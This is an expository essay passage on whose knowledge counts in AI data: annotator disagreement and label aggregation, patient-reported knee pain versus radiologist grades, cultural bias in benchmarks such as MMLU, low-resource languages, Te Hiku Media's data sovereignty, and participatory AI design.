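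The same researchers simulated something close to the slang case, with one annotator who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time. On a set of science questions with four options each, a model trained on Dawid-Skene's labels scored 26.7%, barely better than guessing, compared with 40.9% for majority voting and 44.5% for REALM. REALM also beat both methods on the other four sets of questions.

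The method could side with one annotator against two without an answer key, probably because the language model had already learned some science and its own answer acted as an extra vote. If so, the method would help much less with slang the model had not learned. Ghiasvand and colleagues acknowledge that one score per annotator is too simple, because a person may be reliable on some questions and poor on others. They suggest letting the score depend on the question, but have not tried it.

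### A review of 346 papers

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation, selected from 30,897 published at seven computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025. They conclude that researchers commonly treat disagreement as noise and remove it, usually by majority vote. They argue that on subjects such as toxicity and safety, this silences minorities whose judgement differs for good reasons. They also found that researchers rarely define expertise carefully, and favour formal certificates over knowledge gained from lived experience.

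Some distortion happens before anyone counts votes. Annotators who fear that a client will not pay them try to guess what the client wants. Increasingly, annotators check labels proposed by a model instead of writing their own, and they are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work of disagreeing with it. In both cases, the votes no longer record what the annotators think, and no aggregation rule can recover it.

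Munir and colleagues also criticise the statistics that teams use to show that their annotators agree. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains why simple percentages can mislead. If two annotators each label 5 posts in 100 as threats, they could agree on 90 posts without agreeing on a single threat. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

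κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. The two annotators agree slightly less often than they would by chance.

Even a corrected figure measures only consistency. According to James, low agreement can mean that the instructions are unclear, that the annotators need more training, or that the task is subjective, and each calls for a different remedy. A team that only wants a higher figure can more easily drop the annotators who disagree. In the slang example, dropping those two would produce perfect agreement and leave 40 wrong labels.

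The review describes how this happens better than it shows how often. Munir and colleagues grouped papers by theme and did not count how many used each rule. More than half of the papers (187) came from two conferences on how people use computers, where critics of annotation often publish, and the search terms included "epistemic justice" as well as "label noise". They apply their claim that disagreement is a valuable signal mainly to subjective tasks, where it is much more plausible. The claim would be too broad if it covered every task.

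### Asking patients about their pain

A team that aggregates answers can only choose among those it has collected. In a 2021 study, the computer scientist Emma Pierson and colleagues changed who supplied the answers.

The study was about osteoarthritis of the knee, in which the joint gradually breaks down. Radiologists usually grade its severity from an X-ray on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Researchers developed the scale decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients, even when their X-rays have the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may make the pain worse, or the pain may have a cause inside the knee that the grade doesn't reflect. The explanation matters for treatment because surgery can help only if the problem is in the knee.

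Pierson and colleagues used data on 4,172 people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study of patients with the disease or at high risk of it. Radiologists had graded the X-rays, and the patients had answered questions about pain in each knee, for example when straightening it fully. The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict the patient's pain score from the X-ray alone, then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from other patients.

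On average, Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients', nearly all of whom were white. The researchers measured how much of this gap remained between patients whose knees looked equally bad, first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's prediction. They did the same for the gaps by income and education.

| Patients compared | Gap in pain score | Gap at the same radiologists' grade | Gap at the same network prediction | Share explained by the grade | Share explained by the network |
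|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The radiologists may have read everything correctly, but the scale they used seems to leave out some causes of pain. Ten more radiologists using the same scale would have missed the same causes.

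The network's advantage over the grade cannot be explained entirely by its recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients, because it also predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients alone and within the other groups. The researchers also retrained it without any Black patients. This version reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for versions trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients. Using patients' reports therefore helped even when none came from Black patients, and including Black patients roughly doubled the reduction in the gap.

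The network's predictions accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade, and left more than half of the racial gap unexplained. The comparison somewhat favoured the network, because the researchers had trained it to predict pain, which the grade was not designed to do. Nobody knows which features of the X-ray the network used. Patients are the best authority on how much a knee hurts, but their answers do not show what causes the pain.

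Pierson and colleagues calculated that using the network instead of the grade to define severe disease would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. They called this analysis speculative because they could not observe how surgeons made decisions or whether the extra operations would help.

### What followed the knee study

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* took the study as a model case because its algorithm was built to remedy a health disparity rather than just to detect one. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) continued the technical work in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, using more than 50,000 X-rays from the same collection to examine how well a network could predict pain and other symptoms from a single view of the knee.

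Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes models that later "predicted" from the same collection of X-rays, with surprising accuracy, whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Neither can be seen in a knee X-ray, so the models must have used unintended patterns in the data, which researchers call shortcut learning. This weakens the argument of Pierson and colleagues, who had inferred a cause inside the knee from a successful prediction. It does not refute their result, because joint damage is a plausible cause of pain and they had checked for several shortcuts, including body weight and the clinic that took the X-ray.

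A test on different patients would help, as Pierson and colleagues said. The *Emory Knee Radiograph (MRKR) dataset*, listed in the Registry of Open Data on AWS, is now available and suitable for this. It has 503,261 X-rays from 83,011 patients, 40% of them African American, along with the patients' own pain scores. Chavoshi (2025) used 33,138 of the images to compare ways of predicting pain, including networks trained on general medical images rather than on knees specifically.

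*Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) used the Emory data to study who gets a knee replacement. The researchers sorted 20,030 patients with pain scores into three groups by age, X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. In one group, typical pain was about 8 out of 10, though the X-rays showed only moderate damage. In another, the damage was worse but typical pain was about 4. Black patients made up 54% of the first group and 29% of the second. The first group also had knee replacements more slowly than the second, even after the researchers adjusted for X-ray grade, pain, age, sex and race.

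This could be because surgeons relied on a grade that misses some causes of pain, or because those patients had worse insurance or were more reluctant to have surgery. This study, like the earlier ones, used existing records, and it did not retest Pierson's network. To learn whether adding a prediction of pain to the usual grade helps patients, researchers would have to show doctors both and follow the patients.

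### Whose labels are better?

The knee study compared two sources of labels for something that patients feel. It is harder to find out whether lived experience makes people better annotators of other things. Munir and colleagues say it does, citing a 2025 experiment by Shaun Wallace and colleagues in which people with direct lived experience were significantly more accurate than paid crowdworkers on specialised tasks. But elsewhere in the review they cite the same experiment as evidence that volunteers do better than paid workers because they care about the task. Volunteers may just be more careful, and because the experiment compared unpaid people who knew the subject with paid people who didn't, it cannot separate that effect from the effect of lived experience.

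Other results in the review are clearer. Academic and clinical experts often overestimated how well people with intellectual disabilities would understand simplified texts. The readers were the better source, as the knee patients were, because the question was about them. Annotators were also more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group. This shows that labels depend on who supplies them, but not which labels are more accurate. Members of the targeted group may recognise insults that others miss, or may have a lower threshold for flagging the same insult.

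In a 2016 study, Zeerak Waseem compared crowdworkers with feminist and anti-racist activists as annotators of hate speech on Twitter. The crowdworkers were more likely to label a tweet as hate speech, and systems trained on the activists' labels performed better. Like the Cumbrian farmers, the activists had gained their expertise through practice rather than formal qualifications. Some of the advantage may have come from consistency rather than better judgement, though, because models learn more easily from consistent annotators.

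Certified specialists can also do clearly better, but a careless test may hide this. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three radiologists with general-purpose AI models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced. The test used 500 chest X-rays and took the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer. The three radiologists matched that majority about 95% of the time when all five had agreed on a finding, but only 63% of the time when the five had split three to two.

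This is roughly what simple probability predicts. If 60% of radiologists would give the majority answer, another radiologist has a 60% chance of giving it too, however good she is. Her chance of matching at least 80 of 100 such answers is about 1 in 60,000. On average she would match about 60, not many more than the 50 expected from tossing a coin.

Mixing easy and disputed cases can therefore make a weak system look like an expert. On F1, a measure that falls with both misses and false alarms, the radiologists scored 0.68 overall for enlarged hearts and Gemini 3 scored 0.66. But on the cases where all five radiologists had agreed, Gemini 3 scored 0.35 lower than they did. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the radiologists scored 0.98 on the unanimous cases and the models scored more than 0.22 lower, but the models did slightly better than the radiologists on the split cases. Elangovan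 and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This is good advice, but all five radiologists can agree and still be wrong, and the disputed cases may be the ones where a hospital most needs help.

Expert labels also fail when nobody has time to check them. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark that specialists wrote to be too hard for leading language models. FutureHouse used an AI system to search the literature, had specialists check a sample of the findings, and estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Laboratories have made only a few atoms of it, which decay in about a thousandth of a second, and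 chemists expect that in bulk it would be a reactive solid rather than a gas.

FutureHouse put much of the blame on how the organisers chose questions. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if this would take more than five minutes. Rejecting every question that the models answered correctly also greatly raises the share of faulty questions. If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950, the rule removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It keeps all 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

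The organisers later commissioned their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, and experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Either figure is high for a test where a few points separate the best models. The audit could find these errors because chemistry has a literature to check answers against, and interpreting that literature took specialists. The errors therefore don't show that crowdworkers would have written better chemistry questions.

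### Which questions have a correct answer?

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research to separate the reasons why labels differ. In its basic version, every item has one true answer:

label = true answer + difficulty of the item + tendencies of the annotator + circumstances on the day

Claims that annotators have to mark as true or false can illustrate the three kinds of error. An ambiguous claim about a study of coffee and depression may confuse everyone. An annotator without medical knowledge may consistently get a claim about vitamin D wrong. A tired annotator may click the wrong button despite knowing that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is.

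In the second version, each annotator can have a true answer of their own, and an error is a label that fails to express it. This makes more sense for a question such as whether a joke is offensive. Chew and colleagues also offer a statistical test of which version fits a set of labels better. A team can run a simpler test by asking annotators the same question again a week later. The disagreement is stable if they all repeat their answers, and partly noise if they contradict themselves.

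But a stable disagreement can still have a right answer. The annotators in the slang example would repeat their answers too, and their labels would look just like those of two groups with different views about a joke. The difference is that somebody could find out what the slang means. A question is checkable if something other than annotators' opinions could settle it, such as a biopsy, a later event or the writer's explanation. It is contested if people would still disagree after learning all the relevant facts.

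A single label is a reasonable goal for questions with checkable answers, and finding the answer is usually more useful than refining the vote. For contested questions, researchers have proposed several ways to avoid choosing a single answer.

One option is to keep the full distribution of labels. The team records the post as 60% "harmless" and 40% "threat" and trains the model to predict those proportions. This also suits questions that have a correct answer nobody has been able to check, because a doctor can then see that radiologists were divided. The main drawback is that every item needs several annotators, and even five give only a rough estimate. If 60% of all potential annotators would say "harmless", a panel of five will produce a majority for "threat" about 32% of the time. The proportions also depend on whom the team hired. If one annotator in twenty understands the slang, the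 distribution will show a 5% chance of a threat, which most people would ignore.

Another approach is to model the annotators individually or in groups. Ghiasvand and colleagues mention work by Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues in which models that predicted each annotator's label separately did better than models trained on majority votes. Such models can show, for example, that older and younger readers judge a post differently. They need many labels from each person or group, which is expensive for small groups, and the team may have to store sensitive information about its annotators. Modelling groups can also encourage the assumption that everyone in a group thinks alike. Munir and colleagues object to using age, gender and race as stand-ins for experience.

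In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model learns to predict how individual annotators would label a new post. The developer then specifies a jury, for example one with half its members from the group that a comment is about, and the system reports the jury's predicted verdict. According to Munir and colleagues, changing the jury altered 14% of toxicity decisions. The method makes the choice of judges explicit, so others can dispute it. But somebody still has to choose the jury, and the jurors are simulations, which may be least accurate for the people who supplied the fewest labels.

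Annotators can also talk to one another before they decide. In one study of hate speech from a conflict zone, which Munir and colleagues cite, annotators disagreed on as much as 71% of the material, and discussion among local experts brought out context that a label alone could not convey. Discussion takes much longer than voting, and a confident speaker may persuade people who were right to change their answers. It seems most worthwhile when annotators know different things, because someone who understands the slang can explain it to the others in a sentence.

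Many labels combine a checkable question with a contested one. An annotator can check, at least in principle, whether the teenager meant to threaten someone, and on that question the two annotators who know the slang should count for more than any number who don't. But whether the post is serious enough to report to the police is contested, because the answer depends on how many harmless teenagers one is willing to put under suspicion to catch a dangerous one, and knowing the slang does not settle that. A team that asks only for "threat" or "harmless" gets one answer to both questions and cannot tell which of them its annotators disagreed about.

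## When does an AI system treat local knowledge as universal?

Douglas Lenat founded Cyc, a project to write down common sense, in 1984, hoping that enough everyday facts would keep a program from falling off a "knowledge cliff". Engineers entered the facts one at a time. One fact was that a driver in mid- or late-twentieth-century America is unlikely to get a speeding ticket for going less than 5 miles an hour over the limit. The engineers marked this as "knowledge" rather than "belief" because they thought nobody would dispute it.

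In her 1998 book *Artificial Knowing*, the philosopher Alison Adam asked whose common sense Cyc contained. Keyes and Creel retell her argument in *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (2022). A driver's age, sex, race and type of car can all affect the chance of a ticket, so what seemed obvious to the engineers, who were mostly white, middle-class men, might not seem obvious to everyone. People who disagreed had little chance to object. When Cyc held two conflicting views, the engineers marked at least one as a mere belief, usually the minority's, unless they considered the whole field inexact, as they did economics. They were fairly candid about this, and called Cyc's contents "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe".

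Adam's question was good, but the claim about speeding tickets is more modest than the criticism suggests. The claim is only that a ticket is unlikely in a particular country and period. Suppose police ticket most drivers on 1 in 10,000 such trips and young Black men on 1 in 500. The claim is then true of both groups, but it leaves out the fact that matters most to a young Black man relying on it, which is that his risk is 20 times that of most drivers.

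Adam also criticised Soar, a program based on a general theory of how people solve problems. The evidence for the theory came from young male students at one American university, working alone on artificial tasks. The developers thought it didn't matter who the subjects were. This resembles Forsythe's finding that builders of expert systems let one expert stand for a whole field. Other people may well solve such problems the same way, but researchers would have to test them to find out.

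### Three different complaints

People who say that AI treats local knowledge as universal may be complaining about a category, a test or a method.

Critics object that developers take categories that people made in a particular place, such as "a language", and apply them everywhere. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, draw on research that traces the idea of languages as separate objects with clear borders partly to colonial missionaries. An international standard now gives each language a three-letter code, and developers use such codes to sort their data. But millions of people in India speak Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English, and a system built to handle one language at a time may treat their speech as bad Hindi.

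A category can also determine who is included in a test. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested language models in 30 languages for RWS, which sells translation and AI data services. They included a language only if it had a widely accepted standard form, an authority that sets its rules and a settled spelling. This excluded Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two writing systems. The rule is sensible for a grammar test, which needs agreed answers, and they acknowledge that it favours languages with institutions behind them. But the results don't show how well the models serve Kurdish speakers.

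Critics object that developers draw a test from a single culture and report the score as general ability. MMLU, a widely used test, has a section of moral questions with the instruction to apply "moral standards in the US". The questions are fair because the standard is stated. They become a problem when someone translates them into Yoruba and counts the answers towards a score for general knowledge.

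The third complaint is that computer scientists present their methods as independent of any field. For *The Objective Function*, Moss (2021) spent nearly two years observing people who apply machine learning, in a New York laboratory and at training courses and conferences. At one meeting in 2018, the laboratory's staff were looking for a problem that would show off a new technique. A senior researcher remarked that "your objective function is subjective", meaning that the team could choose any goal for the program to pursue. Moss argues that the mathematical form of this goal nevertheless makes the work look objective.

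The researcher was right that the method applies to different subjects, since the arithmetic that reduces a model's errors is the same for coats and tumours. But deciding which errors matter, and how much, requires knowledge of the subject. Moss's observations are good evidence that practitioners can overlook this, though they don't show how often a system fails as a result.

### How American is a general test?

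The complaint about tests is the easiest of the three to measure. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and developers have long used it to compare language models, often in machine-translated versions. For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou et al., 2024), 200 people reviewed 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject. At least three people read each question and marked whether answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. For 792 questions, or 28%, at least half of the question's reviewers said it did.

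| Field | Questions reviewed | Needed local knowledge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 35% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 | 5% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 23 | 2% |
| Other | 100 | 64 | 64% |

Most of the local knowledge was Western. Of the questions that needed knowledge of a region, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Of those that needed knowledge of a culture, 86.5% were about Western culture and 1.1% about African cultures.

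The 28% figure weights every subject equally, but the full test has about 1,500 questions on professional law and only around 100 on some other subjects, so the share in the whole test may be different. The figure also does not mean that 28% of the answers are wrong outside the United States. The number of amendments to the American constitution is the same everywhere, but a school in Lagos has less reason than one in Boston to care whether a model knows it.

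A single score can hide how well a model does on culturally neutral questions. Suppose model A correctly answers 90% of those questions and 60% of the others, while model B correctly answers 84% of both. With the proportions found here, B looks better overall, scoring 84% to A's 81.6%. But A would be the better choice for a chemistry teacher in Lagos, because chemistry questions are mostly culturally neutral.

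Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the whole sample, then separately on its culturally specific and neutral questions. Compared with the overall ranking, the ranking on culturally specific questions had an average of 5.7 changes per language, while the ranking on neutral questions had 3.4. Part of this difference was inevitable, because neutral questions make up 72% of the sample and so largely determine the overall ranking. Their recommendation to report the two scores separately is still good, since it takes almost no extra work.

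Another solution is to use local questions instead of translating American ones. EPFL's *Beyond translation* describes a test called INCLUDE, whose developers collected over 197,000 questions from local exams in 44 languages, on subjects from literature to marine licensing. These questions cover what local institutions think people should know, but are less likely to cover what people know without taking an exam, such as when to sell a lamb.

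### Languages with little text

A language model learns mostly from text, and people have put far more text online in some languages than in others. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers and Icelandic about 320,000, but Icelandic has a much larger digital presence for its size. Khanna and Li gave each of 7,613 languages one score for its strength among speakers and another for its presence in web pages, Wikipedia and other digital collections. About 27% were above the median for strength but below it for digital presence. Khanna and Li call these languages "Invisible Giants".

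The group's name exaggerates the size of its languages. Khanna and Li describe these roughly 2,000 languages as having millions of speakers, but only about 400 languages have even one million. A language can have far fewer and still be above the median. Using medians also overstates how many languages are well supported digitally. A third of all languages count as digital "Strongholds", yet an earlier survey that Khanna and Li cite found full digital support for only 33.

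The shortage of text seems to affect what models can do. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into another language and back, then compared the results with the originals. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. That share ranges from 41% for English to 0.0001% for Fijian. Squaring the correlation suggests that web share could account for about three quarters of the variation in quality between languages. But companies also invest less in languages with little text, and a correlation cannot separate the two causes.

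*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports a similar drop. The best model it tested, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 93.0 on groups of languages with plenty of digital text and 79.4 on groups with little. The next-best model on the groups with little text scored 64.4.

The largest models have nearly closed the gap on some tests. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* (2025) listed each model's score on translated MMLU questions as a percentage of its English score. For Yoruba, these percentages ranged from 46.1% for the weakest model to 78.9% for the strongest. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% across the 42 languages of Global MMLU, which include Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and scored 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English.

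An average of 94% can hide a failure in one language, since 41 languages could score 95% and the last 53%. Even a perfect score would have limited meaning, because Global MMLU keeps the American questions. If a model correctly answers questions about American law in Yoruba, that is useful evidence of its ability in Yoruba but little evidence of what it knows about Nigeria.

Models' knowledge of particular places has been much more uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of questions about Ethiopia. The report came out in February, so its figures describe models older than Fable 5.1. The language of a question can also affect whether a model produces what it knows. In *The Masked Advantage* (2026), four leading commercial models answered most culture-specific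 questions better in the local language than in English. Weaker models didn't show this advantage because they handled the local language too poorly.

Many people will not use the largest models, however. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the knowledge of a language that a teacher of young children would need. One question was how many consonant sounds the letters "dh" stand for in the Kiswahili word *fedha* (the answer is one). The best models scored above 90% in both Kiswahili and English, but the small ones that could run without an internet connection did much worse.

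| Models | English | Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Flash, the best of the very cheap models | 96.4% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, the best that fits on a phone or tablet | 91.7% | 51.9% |
| Average of models that fit on a phone or tablet | 47% | 24% |

The two tests have different questions, so the gap is approximate, and it is probably too small. To make the tests harder, the team removed every question that all ten models in a trial had answered correctly, which was 58% of the English questions but only 28% of the Kiswahili ones. The team also asked the Kiswahili questions in English, which helped models that read Kiswahili badly.

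The same project shows why local experts are still useful after a model has written the questions. A literacy expert who grew up speaking Kiswahili checked the answer key, mainly adding correct answers that the software had missed. Without that check, a model could have lost marks for correct answers that weren't in the key.

Some of the disadvantage comes from design decisions rather than a lack of text. Models split text into pieces called tokens, and users usually pay by the token. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compares how many tokens different models need for African languages and for English. Llama 3.1 needed 9.7 times as many for Amharic as for English. Its successor, Llama 4, needed about 3 times as many, and this improvement did not require people to write more Amharic text.

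### Learning without collecting the data

Keyes and Creel think that putting more kinds of people into the data can make matters worse, even though it seems an obvious remedy. When critics complained that face recognition worked badly on some groups, companies used the complaint to justify collecting more varied faces. The systems could then be used to watch more people more accurately. Keyes and Creel want models to learn from a wider range of people without giving one organisation all the data and the power that comes with it.

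They suggest federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay where they are. In the usual version, a central computer sends a copy of the model to each participant, for example a phone or a hospital. Each participant improves the copy using its own data and sends back the changes but not the data. The central computer combines the results and repeats the process. The standard rule is a weighted average:

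new model = sum over participants of (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of weights participant k sends back, nₖ is the number of examples participant k has, and n is the total number of examples across all participants.

This protects privacy better than collecting the data centrally, though the changes can reveal something about the data, so developers may add further protection. It does much less for people in a minority. If a community holds 2% of the examples, its version of the model makes up 2% of the average, and the other 98% can easily outweigh whatever is distinctive about its speech. In most such systems, the organisation at the centre also decides what the model is for.

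Keyes and Creel therefore favour multitask federated learning, in which participants can pursue different goals while sharing some of what their models learn. One group might train a model to transcribe its elders' stories, and another to check children's spelling. They write that this is not a "fix", because it does not change which data exist or whose knowledge society values. They also offer no experiment, so it remains to be shown that small groups would get better models this way. A group would still need equipment and somebody who knows how to use it.

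Keyes and Creel have a simpler suggestion for search engines, borrowed from Rodrigo Ochigame. In a search for papers on climate change, nine of the first ten results might come from North America and Western Europe. The engine could instead make sure that the first ten came from at least four regions. This would help someone who wants to know how the problem looks in different places, but it would be less helpful to someone who wants the best estimate of how much the earth has warmed, since that number does not depend on the region. Keyes and Creel accept a limit of this kind when they say that people would rightly abandon a medical system that deliberately avoided recommending the likeliest diagnosis.

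### The broadcaster that kept its recordings

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, keeps its data on its own machines and has also built a speech recogniser for te reo Māori, the Māori language. It had decades of recordings of elders who grew up speaking the language, and transcribing them by hand was very slow. In 2018 it asked speakers to read sentences aloud on a website. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022 that about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours in ten days. The broadcaster trained the recogniser on this speech, and it was 86% accurate. Nvidia, whose software the broadcaster later used, put the figure at 92% in 2024.

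Te Hiku already regarded Māori speakers as experts in Māori. The speakers chose the problem, supplied the data and judged the results, which very few of the specialists in Díaz and Smith's review got to do. Three hundred hours of speech is very little by the standards of commercial speech recognition, so the project is also evidence that a small community can build something useful if enough of its members want it.

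Outside companies also wanted Māori recordings. The broadcaster Te Hiku declined to work with one of them, Lionbridge, an American firm that was collecting speech data. New Zealand schools had punished children for speaking Māori for generations, and Te Hiku's leaders did not want companies that had done nothing to keep the language alive to profit by selling it back to those children's descendants. The elders had also agreed to tell their stories to a local radio station, which did not mean they had agreed to let the recordings train a commercial product. Te Hiku wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, that requires others to get permission to use the data and to use it in ways that benefit Māori.

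Te Hiku wanted speech recognition and built it, but it refused to let somebody else decide what the recordings were for. This refusal was not a claim that only Māori people could understand them.

A community that refuses to share its own archive still has little control over recordings that are already online. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. OpenAI listed 1,381 of those hours as Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded. Te Hiku objected that OpenAI had not asked Māori people for permission.

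The CARE principles for Indigenous data governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, address this problem. Scientists already had the FAIR principles, which ask them to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. These make data easier to share but don't ask who gains from the sharing. CARE adds four demands:

- **Collective benefit.** Indigenous peoples should benefit from the use of their data.
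- **Authority to control.** They should govern data about their people, lands and knowledge.
- **Responsibility.** Those who use the data should show how the use supports Indigenous self-determination, and help communities develop their own skills.
- **Ethics.** Indigenous people's rights and wellbeing should be the main concern throughout, including in later uses of the data.

In Te Hiku's case, the demand for control is convincing for the recordings but harder to apply to the language itself. A Māori speaker in Auckland might be happy to give a company her voice in return for a phone that understands her, and it isn't obvious that a broadcaster in the far north, or any other body, should be able to stop her. The principles give authority to peoples, but members of a people may disagree about who speaks for them. Standpoint theory has the same difficulty when two members of a group contradict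 each other. Unlike most internet users, communities often have councils or elders to make such decisions.

### Does it matter where a claim comes from?

Every claim comes from somewhere, so local origin alone is no objection to treating a claim as universal. Europeans learned about cinchona bark in the Andes, and the quinine in it also acts against malaria in Africa. Only 2% of the science, technology and mathematics questions in Singh and colleagues' sample needed local knowledge. It would be a mistake to judge how widely a claim applies by its source alone, whether that means dismissing Andean medicine as merely local or accepting American engineers' common sense as universal.

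Some claims that are true in one place turn out to be false when applied somewhere new. The scientists who advised the Cumbrian sheep farmers used a model of caesium that was right for clay soil but wrong for peat. This is a factual mistake, and it can be corrected by measuring caesium in peat. Listening to the people who work the land may help someone notice sooner that the measurement is needed.

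A claim can stay true while the advice based on it goes wrong. Imagine a blood test that detects 90% of malaria cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of people who don't have malaria, wherever it is used. In a clinic where 20% of patients with a fever have malaria, a patient who tests positive has a 69% chance of having it. In a clinic where only 1 in 1,000 do, the chance is 0.9%. If a system learned from the first clinic to treat everyone who tests positive, almost everyone it treated in the second would not have malaria, even though what it had learned about the test was still true.

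Relevance depends on what people need. American law is irrelevant to most people in Lagos, but a Nigerian company that sells software in Texas may want to know a good deal about it. Developers have to find out who will use the system and for what. They can't learn this from a test score for 42 languages or from asking which facts are universal.

Completeness is harder to check, because people tend not to notice what they have left out. Adam's question is most useful here. The engineers could have read the speeding rule many times without seeing anything wrong with it. A driver the police often stopped might have spotted the omission at once, and the engineers could then have checked it against records of tickets.

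Making data more accurate does not settle whether it is right to share them. An elder's story on a recording in Te Hiku's archive may be true, complete and relevant to historians everywhere, but that does not give a company permission to use it.

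## Does consulting more people change whose knowledge counts?

Te Hiku's speakers supplied the recordings and decided what to do with them. Developers who involve outsiders usually give them much less control. Developers may call anything from labelling images to running the whole project "participation", so asking what participants can decide is more informative.

### From supplying data to saying no

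At the bottom of the scale of participation, people supply data. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) gives ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, as an example. At the next level people comment on a design, and above that they help to set the goal. At the top, they can stop the project. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) mentions a residents' association in Brooklyn whose members stopped one.

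| What people could do | Example | What limited their power |
|---|---|---|
| Supply data | More than 49,000 online workers checked ImageNet's 14 million or so images | They had no say in how anyone used the images |
| Comment on a design | About 1,000 Americans voted on principles for a chatbot | Researchers chose the method and the final wording |
| Set the goal | Over 400 members of Masakhane, an online community, built translation systems for African languages | Companies could profit from the results |
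| Stop the project | Tenants in Brooklyn opposed their landlord's plan for face recognition at the entrance, and the landlord dropped it in 2019 | They had no formal veto |

Nobody had invited the tenants to take part, and developers rarely invite anyone to the top of the scale. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado et al., 2023) reviewed 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods. All 80 projects let people shape the user interface. Only eight involved them in deciding the system's scope and purpose, and only eight took their advice on the model, for example on which errors it should avoid. None let them conclude that AI was the wrong solution. This last result is partly due to how the sample was chosen, because a project that participants had stopped would probably not have produced a paper about an AI system.

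*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) shows that ambitious participation exists. In its atlas of 131 participatory projects, people took part in problem formulation in 85, and communities led 39. This seems to contradict the review, but the atlas admits only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, which excludes ordinary user testing. It also relies mostly on sources in English and German, and Mushkani warns against treating it as a census. The review is therefore better evidence of what researchers usually do. Díaz and Smith found that professional specialists rarely helped to formulate the problem either.

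### Knowledge, power and legitimacy

People have used participation for different purposes. In the 1970s, Scandinavian researchers helped workers gain more control over the technology in their workplaces. American companies then adopted similar methods to design better office equipment at lower cost, which could improve the product without giving anyone more power. Birhane and colleagues add a much worse precedent from the 1920s, when British colonial governments in Africa ruled through local chiefs and used this apparent participation to claim legitimacy.

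Supporters of participatory AI hope for better knowledge, a fairer distribution of power, and decisions that people have good reason to accept. Each hope needs separate evidence. In the study of knee pain, a model trained on patients' answers predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did, but the patients gained no say in how hospitals would use it. A community might instead choose a less accurate translation system because it can run the system itself. That choice would be evidence of the community's power, and its members might think the loss of accuracy worthwhile.

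Legitimacy is also separate from the quality of a decision, because the fairness of a process does not determine whether its result is good. Collins and Evans separated technical skill from political rights for much the same reason. Birhane and colleagues argue that consultations run by companies cannot replace democratic politics, in which decision-makers answer to citizens. This matters most in areas such as policing, where the state may enforce a system's decisions. A police force that consults fifty residents about face recognition may learn something useful, but those residents cannot authorise its use on behalf of a city.

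### Two hours, no pay and a fixed goal

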